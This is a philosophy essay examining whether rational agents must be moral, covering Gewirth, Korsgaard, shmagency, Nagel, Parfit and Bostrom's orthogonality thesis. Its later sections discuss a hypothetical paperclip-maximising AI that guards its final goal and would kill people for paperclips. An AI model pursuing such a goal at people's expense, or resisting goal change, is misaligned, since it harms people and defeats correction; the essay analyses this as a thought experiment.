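The fifth step is the disputed one. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but he needn't think that she has a duty to. Similarly, the nurse needs his colleagues not to lock him up, but he can do everything possible to stop them without thinking that they would be wronging him. He needs his freedom for every purpose he has, whereas the burglar needs a sleeping householder for only one. That gives the nurse a stronger motive to protect his freedom, but it is hard to see how it gives anyone else a duty.

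Gewirth answers that if the nurse denies that others ought to leave him free, he must accept that they are permitted to take his freedom away, which he can't do if he regards it as necessary. But people often accept this. A chess player can be sure that she can't win without her queen, and do all she can to save it, while accepting that her opponent is permitted to take it. She would contradict herself only if "I must keep my queen" meant that her opponent ought to let her keep it.

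The sixth step has another gap. Suppose the nurse does say that others ought to leave him alone because he needs his freedom. To be consistent, he must let each patient say the same thing for the same reason. Bernard Williams and others have objected that this doesn't commit him to doing what the patients say, because he may think each person's needs give reasons only to that person.

### What the formal proof had to assume

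Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and verified it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference. They weren't trying to defend Gewirth. They wanted to show that a computer could handle an ambitious ethical theory without oversimplifying it. A standard laptop can check the finished proof in under a second, but they had to supply some premises that Gewirth had left out:

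- Goodness: if something is possible, and it is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, then it ought to be the case.
- "Ought implies ought to can": if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (Kant's more familiar principle says only that it is possible.)
- Interference: someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not possible in the circumstances.

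The proof starts from the claim that my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me. By the first premise, I therefore ought to have them. By the second, it ought to be possible for me to have them, so by the third, nobody ought to interfere with my having them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim right as an obligation on everyone not to interfere, so I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being.

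The interference premise is odd, because it implies that if a landslide makes it impossible for me to be free, some individual must be interfering with me. But the argument depends more on the goodness premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation in it as instrumental, and an instrumental obligation would normally fall on the agent whose end it serves. If I need to be free, then I ought to look after my freedom. But their formula is only that my freedom ought to obtain, without specifying who has the obligation, and a few lines later they use the same "ought" for everyone else's obligation not to interfere. So the premise contains the disputed step from needing something to having a right to it, and the malicious nurse can reject the premise for the same reason as before.

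They also had to assume that agency is an essential property of whatever has it, which implies that anything that counts as an agent from its own point of view counts as one from everyone else's. And they proved Gewirth's principle "valid" in a special sense that comes from David Kaplan's work on words such as "I" and "here", meaning that it is true from every agent's point of view, given the premises. The sentence "I am here now" is valid in this sense because it is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else.

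Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also discuss a proposal by Kornai, who suggested using Gewirth's principle to ensure that an artificial general intelligence would always respect basic human rights. A system designed to follow the principle would contradict itself if it violated anyone's rights. But the proof doesn't show that the system would accept the principle just because it was an agent. If the goodness premise is optional, its designers would have to build in that premise as well.

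### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to show that we have moral obligations to other people. She starts from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, rather than from rights.

One of Korsgaard's examples is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves the money to his worthless nephew instead. She could easily suppress it. She hates injustice, but she has read Hume and knows that she hates it because unjust acts usually do harm, whereas this one would do good. She decides that her disapproval is not a reason against suppressing the will. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop reflecting there. The lawyer now feels inclined to do whatever is most useful, but she can ask whether that inclination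 is a reason either.

To settle the question, she needs a principle for choosing which of her desires to act on. Korsgaard thinks we find such principles in our practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves and find our lives worth living. A woman might value herself as a psychiatrist, a friend and a member of her church. Being a psychiatrist gives her a reason to keep her patients' secrets. If that identity matters enough to her, she is obliged to keep them, because she could not reveal them and still be the person she values being.

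This doesn't yet rule out the malicious nurse, who might value himself as his patients' enemy. Korsgaard accepts that the argument so far allows someone to be an egoist, or to act on whatever desire he has at the moment. She says that moral obligation is "not yet on the table".

Korsgaard next asks why we need practical identities at all. She answers that we are human beings, reflective animals who can't act without some conception of who we are. The psychiatrist's roles give her reasons partly because she, like every human being, needs such roles. So if she treats any of them as a source of reasons, she must also treat her humanity as one. Korsgaard finds a simpler version of the argument in Kant. We take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important.

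This inference is open to doubt, because an agent's choices might make things worth pursuing without the agent having any value, just as a queen can make a man a knight without being a knight herself. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard restates the argument to connect conferring value more closely with having it. She argues that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, and so worthy of rational pursuit, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. But Rawls's grass-counter can think that counting grass is good for him and have no opinion about whether it is good absolutely. Korsgaard could reply that he is then not really treating counting grass as worth doing, but Sharon Street thinks that valuing something has only formal requirements.

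### An agent that values only its own humanity

Suppose the malicious nurse grants all of this. He values his own humanity and sees that each of his patients must value theirs. Korsgaard admits that consistency requires nothing more of him, since he can still think that he has his reasons and they have theirs.

To get further, she argues that reasons can't be private in this way. Wittgenstein had argued that there can't be a language that is in principle impossible to share, because nothing would count as using its words wrongly. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings in that both involve a rule somebody could break, and that if I can bind myself by such a rule, I must be able to bind you by it too. She also points out how hard it is to ignore other people. If I call your name in the street, you either stop or have to make an effort to keep walking, and probably feel that you owe me an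 excuse.

In Korsgaard's main example, a victim asks her tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard thinks he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. This obligation would come from his being a person, and he can't understand the question without recognising that his victim is a person too. So he must admit he has an obligation to stop.

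This is a powerful argument against a nurse who resents being hurt. If he thinks other people owe him some restraint, he needs to explain why he owes his patients none, and "I am me" is a weak explanation. But he might hate being hurt and fight back as hard as he could without thinking that anyone owed him restraint, just as the burglar might run from the householder's dog without accusing it of anything. The argument would then fail, because it relies on his believing that others have an obligation to him that he must also have to his patients.

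The comparison with language doesn't close this gap. It implies that other people must be able to understand our reasons, and the nurse's patients can understand his. They know what he wants and why he locks the medicine cupboard, but this doesn't give them a reason to die. If understanding someone's reasons meant sharing them, the nurse would acquire his patients' reasons and they would acquire his. Korsgaard could answer that his aims don't provide real reasons, because he couldn't endorse them if he reflected properly. But the argument was supposed to show this, so she can't assume it.

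Korsgaard also describes a student and a teacher trying to find a time to meet. She thinks it is natural to say that they are reasoning together towards one shared decision. If reasons were private, each would have to think alone and then announce the result. Her description seems right for most students and teachers, but two generals can agree on a time for a ceasefire by exchanging the same sort of remarks, without either treating the other's survival as a reason for anything.

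### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) raises an objection that would apply even if these arguments had no gaps. He imagines a sceptic who agrees that every agent is committed to certain norms but doesn't care about being an agent. The sceptic is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever feature commits agents to those norms.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with Enoch's comparison to chess. You aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct and others mistakes. But if the building is about to collapse, you should leave, and it doesn't matter that advancing your rook is the correct move. The rules of chess matter to you only if you have some reason to play, and Enoch thinks the norms of agency matter only if you have some reason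 to be an agent. Constitutivists can't derive that reason from agency without assuming that agency already matters.

The obvious reply is that we can leave a game of chess but can't leave agency, since deciding not to act is itself an act. Korsgaard says that human beings are "condemned to choice and action". Silverstein, himself a constitutivist, thinks this reply fails because we stop being agents whenever we fall asleep. We can't deliberately stop acting without first performing an act, but he also can't leave his office without first doing something there, and he can still leave. Enoch adds that being unavoidable doesn't give a thing authority. A man who has fallen off a roof can't stop falling, but that doesn't mean he ought to fall.

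A better reply, from David Velleman and Luca Ferrero, is that only an agent can ask for a reason. Velleman points out that Enoch's question is ambiguous, because either an agent or a shmagent might be asking it.

The question of whether to be an agent makes sense when an agent asks it. People face it when they decide whether to have a general anaesthetic, or whether to throw themselves on a grenade to save their friends. Silverstein argues that the norms of agency can settle such questions, and that by those norms we should sometimes stop being agents. Suppose that all action aims at pleasure and that we therefore ought to do whatever brings us the most. People who think too much about pleasure often get less of it, so under this norm we might well have reason to spend less time deliberating. We would still be following the norm if we did so for that reason. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency”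 Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense when a shmagent asks it. On his view, only something that can act on the basis of reasoning can have reasons to act. A sleeping man has no reason to wake up, because waking up isn't something he could do for a reason. Inventing the word "raction" for whatever rocks do wouldn't show that rocks have reasons for raction.

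In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch replies by comparing his challenge with scepticism about knowledge. Someone who uses reasoning to argue that we should never trust reasoning may defeat himself, but that wouldn't show that reasoning is trustworthy, and people who trust it could still worry about whether they should. Similarly, if nobody can coherently ask from outside agency why they should be an agent, it doesn't follow that the norms of agency deserve to be followed. Silverstein reports that Enoch also thinks the question "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" makes sense on its face, which is some evidence that reasons extend beyond agency.

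Silverstein answers that the question makes sense only because we hear it as one asked by an agent. He and Enoch disagree about what a reason is. Enoch allows that constitutivists might escape his objection by showing that being a reason just is being related in the right way to the aim of agency, as being water just is being H2O. There would then be no further question about whether that aim mattered. Silverstein thinks constitutivists have been offering this account all along.

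Silverstein's defence works well for agents who ask whether to go on being agents, but it assumes that anything able to deliberate has the aim that constitutivists attribute to agents. Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) accepts that it would be self-defeating for an agent to turn itself into a shmagent, but imagines shmagents who were never agents. They are intelligent and knowledgeable, weigh up options, and can explain their actions. They lack only the feature from which constitutivists derive the norms. It would be strange to say that they have no reasons for anything.

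Silverstein's answer to creatures like these is that if the feature is really what makes action possible, nothing without it could look much like an agent, just as a game with no board, no pieces and different rules would look nothing like chess. This is a good answer when the feature is something like the capacity to act on reasoning, but not when it is valuing everyone's humanity, because the malicious nurse lacks that feature and still looks very much like an agent.

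### Two ways to escape a norm

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that people in this debate have conflated two ways of escaping a norm. If etiquette forbids flip-flops at formal dinners and you wear them anyway, you have broken the rule, but you can say that the rule doesn't matter. Hanson calls this normative escapability. If you ought to move your queen in a chess game, but the telephone rings and you never return to the game, you have done nothing wrong even by the standards of chess, because they apply only while you are playing. Hanson calls this jurisdictional escapability, and she thinks it is a hallmark of constitutive norms.

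She argues that norms of belief work the same way. In an example she takes from Adam Leite, someone standing near a door at a convention centre idly notices that everyone who comes out has a dog. The bystander now has excellent evidence that the next person will have one too. She does nothing wrong by not forming that belief if the matter doesn't interest her, but she ought to form it if she is curious and looks at the same evidence. Her duty depends on whether she is engaged in the inquiry, as a chess player's duty depends on whether he is still in the game.

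Moral norms fit this pattern less well. Suppose the kind nurse promises to give a patient an injection at six o'clock, then takes a sleeping pill at five. At six she is asleep, so she isn't an agent. If her duty worked like a chess player's duty to move a queen, it would have lapsed when she fell asleep, but she has obviously let the patient down. A constitutivist can say that she went wrong at five, when she was still an agent and the norms of agency applied to her decision to take the pill. This seems correct, but it weakens the comparison with chess, because the rules of chess don't cover whether to go on playing.

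Hanson thinks her distinction considerably weakens Enoch's objection in the moral case. A norm can have full force over everyone within its jurisdiction even if they can leave. So the malicious nurse can't dismiss the norms of agency just because he could take a sleeping pill, but he can still deny that any of those norms requires him to be kind.

Hanson also separates two kinds of constitutive rule. If you break the first kind, you aren't playing chess at all, whereas if you break the second kind, such as a rule against missing a checkmate, you are playing chess badly. If respect for humanity were a rule of the first kind, the nurse wouldn't be an agent, and so he couldn't be an irrational one. Constitutivists need it to be a rule of the second kind, so that he counts as an agent who acts badly. But missing a checkmate counts as a mistake because the player is trying to win. The constitutivist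 therefore has to show that the nurse, in working for his patients' deaths, was trying to do something that those deaths would frustrate.

### How much to build into agency

Whether a constitutivist can show this depends on how much the theory requires of an agent. On a thin account, an agent needs only some basic capacity or aim. Velleman, for example, thinks action aims at intelligibility, so agents try to do what makes sense to them. The nurse may well have this aim, but he can satisfy it by acting on his hatred of his patients, because he knows he hates them and acting on it makes sense to him. Silverstein mentions, but disagrees with, an objection of this kind from Kieran Setiya, who argues that the norm of agency isn't substantial enough to tell us what to do.

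Michael Smith, who turned to agency after giving up on convergence, uses a richer account of what an agent is. He starts from an ideal agent, which is as good as possible at knowing the world and satisfying its desires. Such an agent relies on its future self to keep reasoning well, so Smith thinks it must want to protect that self's ability to do so. He then argues that it would be arbitrary to protect its own abilities and not other agents', and concludes that an ideal agent wants to help others and not interfere with them. This would make the nurse less than ideal. But the nurse can reply that protecting only his own abilities isn't arbitrary, because he relies on his future self and not on his patients. Enoch, in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, argues that Smith's theory is still vulnerable to the shmagency objection. The nurse could ask why he should try to be Smith's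 kind of ideal agent when being a clever, well-informed murderer would suit him better.

A thicker account doesn't have to commit agents to kindness. Katsafanas defends a version of constitutivism, based on Nietzsche, in which agents aim to encounter and overcome resistance. By itself, that aim might give the nurse a reason to look for patients who are harder to kill.

Constitutivists could also treat agency as a kind of thing with its own standard of excellence. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is a form of Aristotelianism with new terminology. On such a view, the nurse might be a defective agent in the way a blunt knife is a defective knife. But unlike the knife, he can ask what reason he has to meet the standard. And if the standard is only to plan and act effectively, he may already meet it.

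So constitutivists face a trade-off. If being an agent requires only having purposes and choosing means to them, the nurse can hardly deny that he is one, but this commits him to very little. If it requires valuing the humanity of others, any agent is committed to a good deal of morality, but the nurse has a much better case for denying that he is an agent in that sense. He could still plan and deliberate, as Leffler's shmagents do, and he wouldn't be contradicting himself.

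## Whether knowing about others' interests requires caring about them

The malicious nurse knows that his patients are people and that their pain is as real as his own. If knowing this commits him to caring about them, his goal conflicts with what he knows, and we can criticise it without relying on any theory of agency.

Nagel argued for such a commitment in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He began with prudence. Suppose a woman will move to Lisbon next spring and will have reason to speak Portuguese there. She has a reason to take lessons now, even if she doesn't want to. On Nagel's account, she can see this reason because she thinks of the present as one time among others that are equally real. If she saw no reason to prepare, she would be treating next spring as less real than today.

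Nagel thought altruism works the same way, with other people in place of other times. He used "altruism" to mean a willingness to act for the sake of other people's interests, which need not involve great sacrifice. As Korsgaard explains, his central idea is that each of us is one person among others who are equally real.

The argument needs a distinction between two kinds of reason. We can state an agent-neutral reason without referring back to the person who has it, as in "this would relieve someone's pain". An agent-relative reason does refer back to that person, as in "this would relieve my pain". Roughly, the argument runs:

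1. Anything I can believe about myself, I can also believe about the same person without thinking of that person as me.
2. When I judge that I have a reason to do something, I accept a justification for doing it, and this can move me to act.
3. If I really see myself as one person among others, I should accept the same justification when I think about my situation impersonally.
4. An agent-relative reason fails this test, because it has force for me only while I think of the person concerned as me.
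5. So if I accept agent-relative reasons that have no agent-neutral counterpart, I am treating myself as real in a way that other people are not.

Nagel called this a form of solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one. He meant that selfish people's reasoning would make sense if they were alone in the universe, not that they claim to be.

If the argument works, the malicious nurse who takes an aspirin is treating his headache as a reason to act, so he must treat a patient's headache as a reason too. But he can resist the third step. He can think impersonally that the man at the desk has a reason to take an aspirin, and that the woman in bed four has a reason to press her buzzer, while regarding everyone as equally real. Both thoughts are about what would justify somebody in acting, and neither moves him to act. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out,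 assessing Nagel's argument means re-examining his claim that a judgment about reasons includes accepting a justification for acting.

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon published a long critique of Nagel's argument in 1974. According to *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas 2026), the critique was so damaging that Nagel gave the argument up.

### Other people and other times

Henry Sidgwick gave the egoist a reply to the analogy long before Nagel wrote. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental. The woman who has to take the lessons will herself need Portuguese next spring, whereas the patient in bed four is someone else. An egoist can therefore say that it is reasonable to care about one's own life in a way that one does not care about other people's.

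Sidgwick also saw that this reply could be challenged. The egoist asks why he should give up some of his own happiness for another person's greater happiness, but someone else could ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Sidgwick thought this challenge might succeed if Hume was right that a lasting self is a fiction, but he did not believe Hume was right.

Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argues that the challenge works without any theory about the self. He compares three views of what we have most reason to do. According to Rational Benevolence, everyone should aim for the greatest total happiness. According to the Self-interest Theory, each person should aim for whatever is best for them over their whole life. According to the Present-aim Theory, an agent's reasons depend on what the agent wants or values at the time of acting.

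| | Can a reason depend on who the agent is? | Can a reason depend on the time of acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest Theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim Theory | Yes | Yes |

The Self-interest Theory allows me to single out myself but not the present. Parfit thinks this is hard to defend, because "I" picks out one person in the way that "now" picks out one time, and anyone deciding what to do is asking "What shall I do now?" In his example, I think that somebody had to do a ghastly job, but wish it weren't me. Similarly, I can think that I had to do it sooner or later, but wish I weren't doing it now. If my own feelings can matter more to me because I am more directly related to them, then my present feelings can matter more to me now for a similar reason.

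Parfit also suggests why Sidgwick missed this. Sidgwick believed that happiness is the only thing worth aiming for, so the version of the Present-aim Theory that would have occurred to him is that each person should aim only to be as happy as possible right now. That is absurd, since nobody would ever have a reason to do something for the sake of later happiness. But the Present-aim Theory doesn't require people to have that aim, and their present aims include their future comfort, their children and the causes they support.

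So anyone who discounts other people needs a reason not to discount other times. This is a problem only for people who want to discount other people but not other times, and there are two ways to be consistent. Nagel wanted us to become impartial about both people and times. Parfit thought that if reasons can be relative at all, they can be relative to both people and times. On his version of the Present-aim Theory, a pattern of concern isn't irrational merely because it fails to give the most weight to the best outcome overall. If the malicious nurse cares about neither his patients nor his own old age, the challenge gives him no reason to change.

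An egoist could also refuse to give an argument for treating persons and times differently. Adams doesn't find the Self-interest Theory plausible either, but can't see why people who do should need such an argument. Parfit gives no argument for his view that pain has a rational importance that the smell of eucalyptus lacks. He thinks it obvious, and an egoist may find the difference between persons and times just as obvious.

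Sidgwick concluded that there are no truths about whether impartial or self-interested reasons are stronger when they conflict. Parfit, a leading objectivist, later claimed in *Conflicting reasons* (2016) that there are such truths, though imprecise ones. He thinks that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but that people sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly. On this view, someone can sometimes favour himself over others without any failure of reason.

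### Learning which person you are

In an undergraduate philosophy journal, Thomas tries to revive Nagel's conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on the language of reasons. He asks us to imagine an impersonal being that controls what everyone does and knows every fact about everyone, including exactly what each person's experience is like. This being has no reason to make person A act for A's benefit at B's expense, because it knows that A's happiness feels like "mine" to A and B's happiness feels the same way to B.

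Now suppose the being jumps into A's mind and finds itself being A. According to Thomas, it learns nothing from this, though it may seem to learn that A's happiness is its own and so to gain a reason to favour A. It already knew that A has the experience of being A, and A's thought "I am A" adds nothing to that. So if that knowledge gave the impersonal being no reason to favour A, the thought "I am A" can't give A one either.

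One objection is that we do learn things of this sort. A patient may know that the man in bed six is allergic to penicillin without realising that he is that man. When he finds out, he refuses a penicillin injection. But Thomas could say that the patient already had a reason to want the man in bed six to be safe, and has learned only that he can protect him by refusing the injection, which a perfectly impartial person would also need to know.

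A more serious difficulty is that Thomas doesn't give the impersonal being any values. He distinguishes having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally from merely having no reason to favour anyone. If the being has no reason to promote anybody's happiness, and jumping into A's mind adds no reasons, then A has no reason to promote anybody's happiness, including A's own, which doesn't help the patients. To reach altruism, Thomas would need to assume that happiness already gives reasons to an observer who isn't anyone in particular, and that is roughly what egoists deny.

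### Jane's hamburger and Jill's slaves

In 2013, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, argued over a version of the same claim. In an example from *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by crazy88 and a co-author, Jane is ordering dinner at a new restaurant. The monkfish is wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if the chef is bad, while the hamburger is edible either way. Jane has no idea how good the chef is. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, she should order the hamburger.

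David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, objected in the comments that this was a poor picture of rationality. The guide had defined its subject as the choices of an ideal, perfectly rational agent. Jane has a mild preference for a hamburger, and a cow has a very strong preference not to have her throat slit. Pearce thought an ideal agent wouldn't let the weaker preference override the stronger one.

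Pearce starts from the premise that a rational agent must represent the world accurately. Jane's own desires are vivid to her and the cow's terror is faint only because she has no direct access to the cow's mind. The difference comes from her limited knowledge, much as distant mountains look small because of where the viewer stands. Natural selection built us to experience the world as if each of us were at its centre, because creatures that did so left more descendants. If Jane could experience the cow's terror as directly as her own hunger, she would give it the weight it deserves. Pearce concludes that an ideal agent would correct for this bias and weigh all preferences by their strength, whoever has them.

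He extended the argument to cruelty. People who enjoy watching others panic, he said, misrepresent what panic is like, because their own pleasure distorts their idea of what the victim feels. If he is right, the agent that wants suffering could be faulted for a mistake about suffering after all. But enjoying someone's agony is different from believing that agony is enjoyable. A man who celebrates his rival's bankruptcy knows that bankruptcy is unpleasant, and would stop celebrating if he learned that his rival was happy.

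In another of Pearce's examples, Jill and Jane live in a slave-owning society. Both want a comfortable life, reject moral realism, and know that their slaves want freedom more than they themselves want comfort. Jill frees her slaves and Jane keeps hers. One critic asked whether Pearce had to be a moral realist to compare different agents' preferences. He replied that Jill doesn't need moral realism here, just as she doesn't need it to leave her savings alone for her old age. In his view, she can't now feel her older self's wish not to be destitute, any more than she can feel her slaves' desire for freedom.

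Pearce is right about Jill. She can believe that her slaves want freedom more than she wants comfort, and act on that belief, without thinking that there are moral truths, because the belief is about minds. Utility theory doesn't supply this comparison, since each agent's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit, but nobody needs a formal scale to see that a terrified cow minds its situation more than a slightly hungry diner does. The example explains how an anti-realist can be impartial, but not why Jane is irrational if she isn't impartial.

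The critics' main reply was that Jane has no false belief. Egoists know that other creatures have minds but care more about themselves. Someone fooled by the distance of a mountain thinks it is smaller than it is, but Jane needn't make that mistake about the cow's terror. A robot would also be at the centre of its own view of the world, because that is where its sensors are. This would not be an illusion, and it is true of even the most altruistic person.

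They also asked how someone else's preference was supposed to affect what an agent does. It can do so only if something connects it to the agent's planning. In humans, natural selection provided some connections, such as our concern for our children. An agent designed from scratch might have none.

The critics' standard example was Clippy, an artificial agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. One commenter argued that Clippy would have to care about rationality to achieve anything, that rationality involves objectivity, and that there is nothing objectively special about paperclips. The reply was that Clippy doesn't have to believe paperclips are objectively special. It needs accurate beliefs about steel, factories and people, but it wants paperclips whether or not they are special.

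### What each side has to assume

Pearce needs the premise that fully understanding a preference involves being moved by it. One commenter in the thread broke this into two questions, about whether knowing a mental state requires feeling it and whether feeling it requires being motivated by it. Pearce needs both to be true: you must feel a mental state yourself to know everything about it, and you can't feel it without wanting to do something about it.

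He mentioned that drugs can apparently produce bliss without desire, which makes the second answer harder to defend. If someone can feel bliss without being moved to seek it, they may also be able to fully grasp a feeling without being moved by it. Agony may be different, since it is hard to imagine feeling it without wanting it to stop.

Even if Jane had to feel the cow's terror to understand it, copying that terror into her mind might not help the cow. The cow is afraid for herself, so if Jane acquired exactly the same state, she would be afraid for herself too, and might run out of the restaurant. To want to save the cow, Jane has to recognise that the terror belongs to the cow and still treat it as a reason to act. Nagel tried to justify this step, whereas Pearce assumed it.

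The critics need to assume that a mind could know all about a preference without being motivated by it. This seems possible to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, because he thinks that when we feel happy, our brains are partly registering that we are motivated to continue. On his account, we can't see this mechanism from the inside, so the motivation seems to belong to happiness itself, and we imagine that any mind that understood happiness would feel it. If the motivation is only one part of the mechanism, someone could build a mind that knew everything about happiness but lacked that part.

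This is plausible, but it holds only if we can explain feelings completely in terms of mechanisms. Someone who thinks that no such explanation could tell you what agony is like will doubt that the unmoved mind knows everything. Yudkowsky and Pearce would both need a theory of consciousness to settle the point.

Some critics argued that "rationality" on the forum meant getting what you want and believing what is true, and that neither includes any requirement about what to want. But a definition can't refute Pearce's view that an agent with wholly true beliefs would have different wants.

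### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom had published a more careful version of the critics' view the year before. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, or filling as much of the universe as it can reach with paperclips. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

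We can expect this independence because the same reasoning can serve different ends. A planner predicts the result of each action it could take and picks the action whose result it ranks highest. If we change the ranking, as we did for the nurse and her opposite, the planner's knowledge and skill can stay the same. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or equally easy to build into a machine.

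Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may not have room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false taken literally. He excludes goals so complex that the agent would need 20 years to check what it wanted, and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of manageable complexity that doesn't refer to their own intelligence.

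Armstrong argues that denying this claim commits us to a great deal. If there were a goal that no highly capable agent could have, then a society with a million years, huge resources and every motive to build an agent with that goal would have to fail. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Armstrong adds that a well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve the goal would be unable to, which he thinks conflicts with everything we know about human nature.

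The example of a society shows that intelligent people can serve almost any goal, but not that they would have it for its own sake. People might work hard at making paperclips because someone had threatened to kill them if they didn't, but then making paperclips would be a means of staying alive. Still, anyone who accepts that people can serve the goal brilliantly for a lifetime needs to explain what would stop a mind from doing the same work without the threat.

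### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of motivation. It is distinct from the Humean view of reasons, because someone could accept it and still hold that some reasons don't depend on desire.

The Humean theory of motivation would help Bostrom. One might worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that making paperclips at the cost of human lives is wrong, and that this belief would make it stop. If beliefs can't motivate alone, this won't happen unless the agent also wants to avoid doing wrong. But Bostrom gives three ways in which his thesis could hold even if Hume was mistaken:

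- Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough standing desire could override them. The agent would feel some pull towards sparing people and make paperclips anyway.
- An agent could be as intelligent as you like and never acquire the beliefs in question.
- Someone might build a system with great powers of planning whose workings are so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about how beliefs and desires are related would then not apply to it.

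These are possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't prove any of them. An opponent could argue that moral beliefs always outweigh other motives in a perfectly clear mind and that nothing could plan well across the whole world without beliefs, but would then have to defend both claims as well as the claim that Hume was wrong.

Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" so that his thesis would not depend on such disputes. He wanted to predict what powerful systems might do, and for that it matters whether they are good at achieving their goals. He allows that there may be objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and obey. The thesis could still be true, because an agent might be very good at planning but lack whatever other faculty full rationality requires. He says the same of Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who might be highly intelligent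 even if he is not fully rational.

### Three conditions for intelligence to bring moral goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that this use of "intelligence" is too narrow. A superintelligent machine is supposed to outdo humans in virtually every domain, and they count ethics as one. They argued that such a machine would therefore reflect on its goals and recognize that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people.

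Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could reflect on its goals. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and at this point its only final goal is still to maximise paperclips. If it considers switching to preserving ecosystems, it will judge the switch by which choice leads to more paperclips, and usually that will be keeping its current goal.

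An agent can sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines an even more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems and makes the paperclip maximiser an offer. If the maximiser changes its final goal, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser agrees because the deal serves its current goal, not because it has discovered that ecosystems matter more.

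Müller and Cannon objected that it was arbitrary to suppose that a paperclip-maximising machine can think about robbing banks but can't realise that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the machine can consider both thoughts equally easily, but whether greater intelligence would lead it to accept the second depends on whether that thought is true. We wouldn't expect greater intelligence to make a machine more likely to believe something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means bad by the machine's own goal, then killing everyone isn't bad when it makes no difference to the number of paperclips. If "bad" means that it reduces the pleasure in the world, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still ask why it should care.

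To get from intelligence to moral goals, Häggström says, three things would have to be true together:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them is compelled to act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Some of the LessWrong commenters argued for the first two conditions but not the third. One argued that if harming cows really is bad, anyone who responds properly to evidence ought to believe it is. That seems right if there is evidence to respond to, but Jane could form the belief and still order the hamburger. Railton, who is a realist, thinks the sensible knave can fully understand justice and go on stealing, so he would reject the third condition.

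Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, though he doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence of the paperclip maximiser is partly circular. When a colleague suggested that the machine might see that another goal was worthier and switch to it, Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been simply to maximise paperclips. But this reply assumes that an intelligent agent can have such a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order denies.

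He reports Armstrong's suggestion that there may be a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. If an agent's goals change as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goals, while the Tall Order allows it to settle only on the true morality. Perhaps a reflective agent could settle on only a limited number of goals. Where the agent started would then matter more than how much reflection it needed to get there.

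### Knowledge and values that evolved together

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the thesis on biological grounds, arguing that real minds can't separate what they know from what they value because the two evolved together. An animal that tastes a bitter berry and spits it out is both predicting that the berry may be poisonous and judging it to be bad. When the animal looks at a scene, it picks out possible food and predators and mostly ignores the rest, so what it sees isn't a neutral record.

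Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs values to do this selecting. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen puts a game at about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. No computer could work through them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. The difficulty of knowing what to ignore is called the frame problem. Humans cope because many concerns direct our attention and keep one another in check. Heylighen argues that an agent that judged everything by one fixed goal would have to examine every possible consequence for that goal and would never finish.

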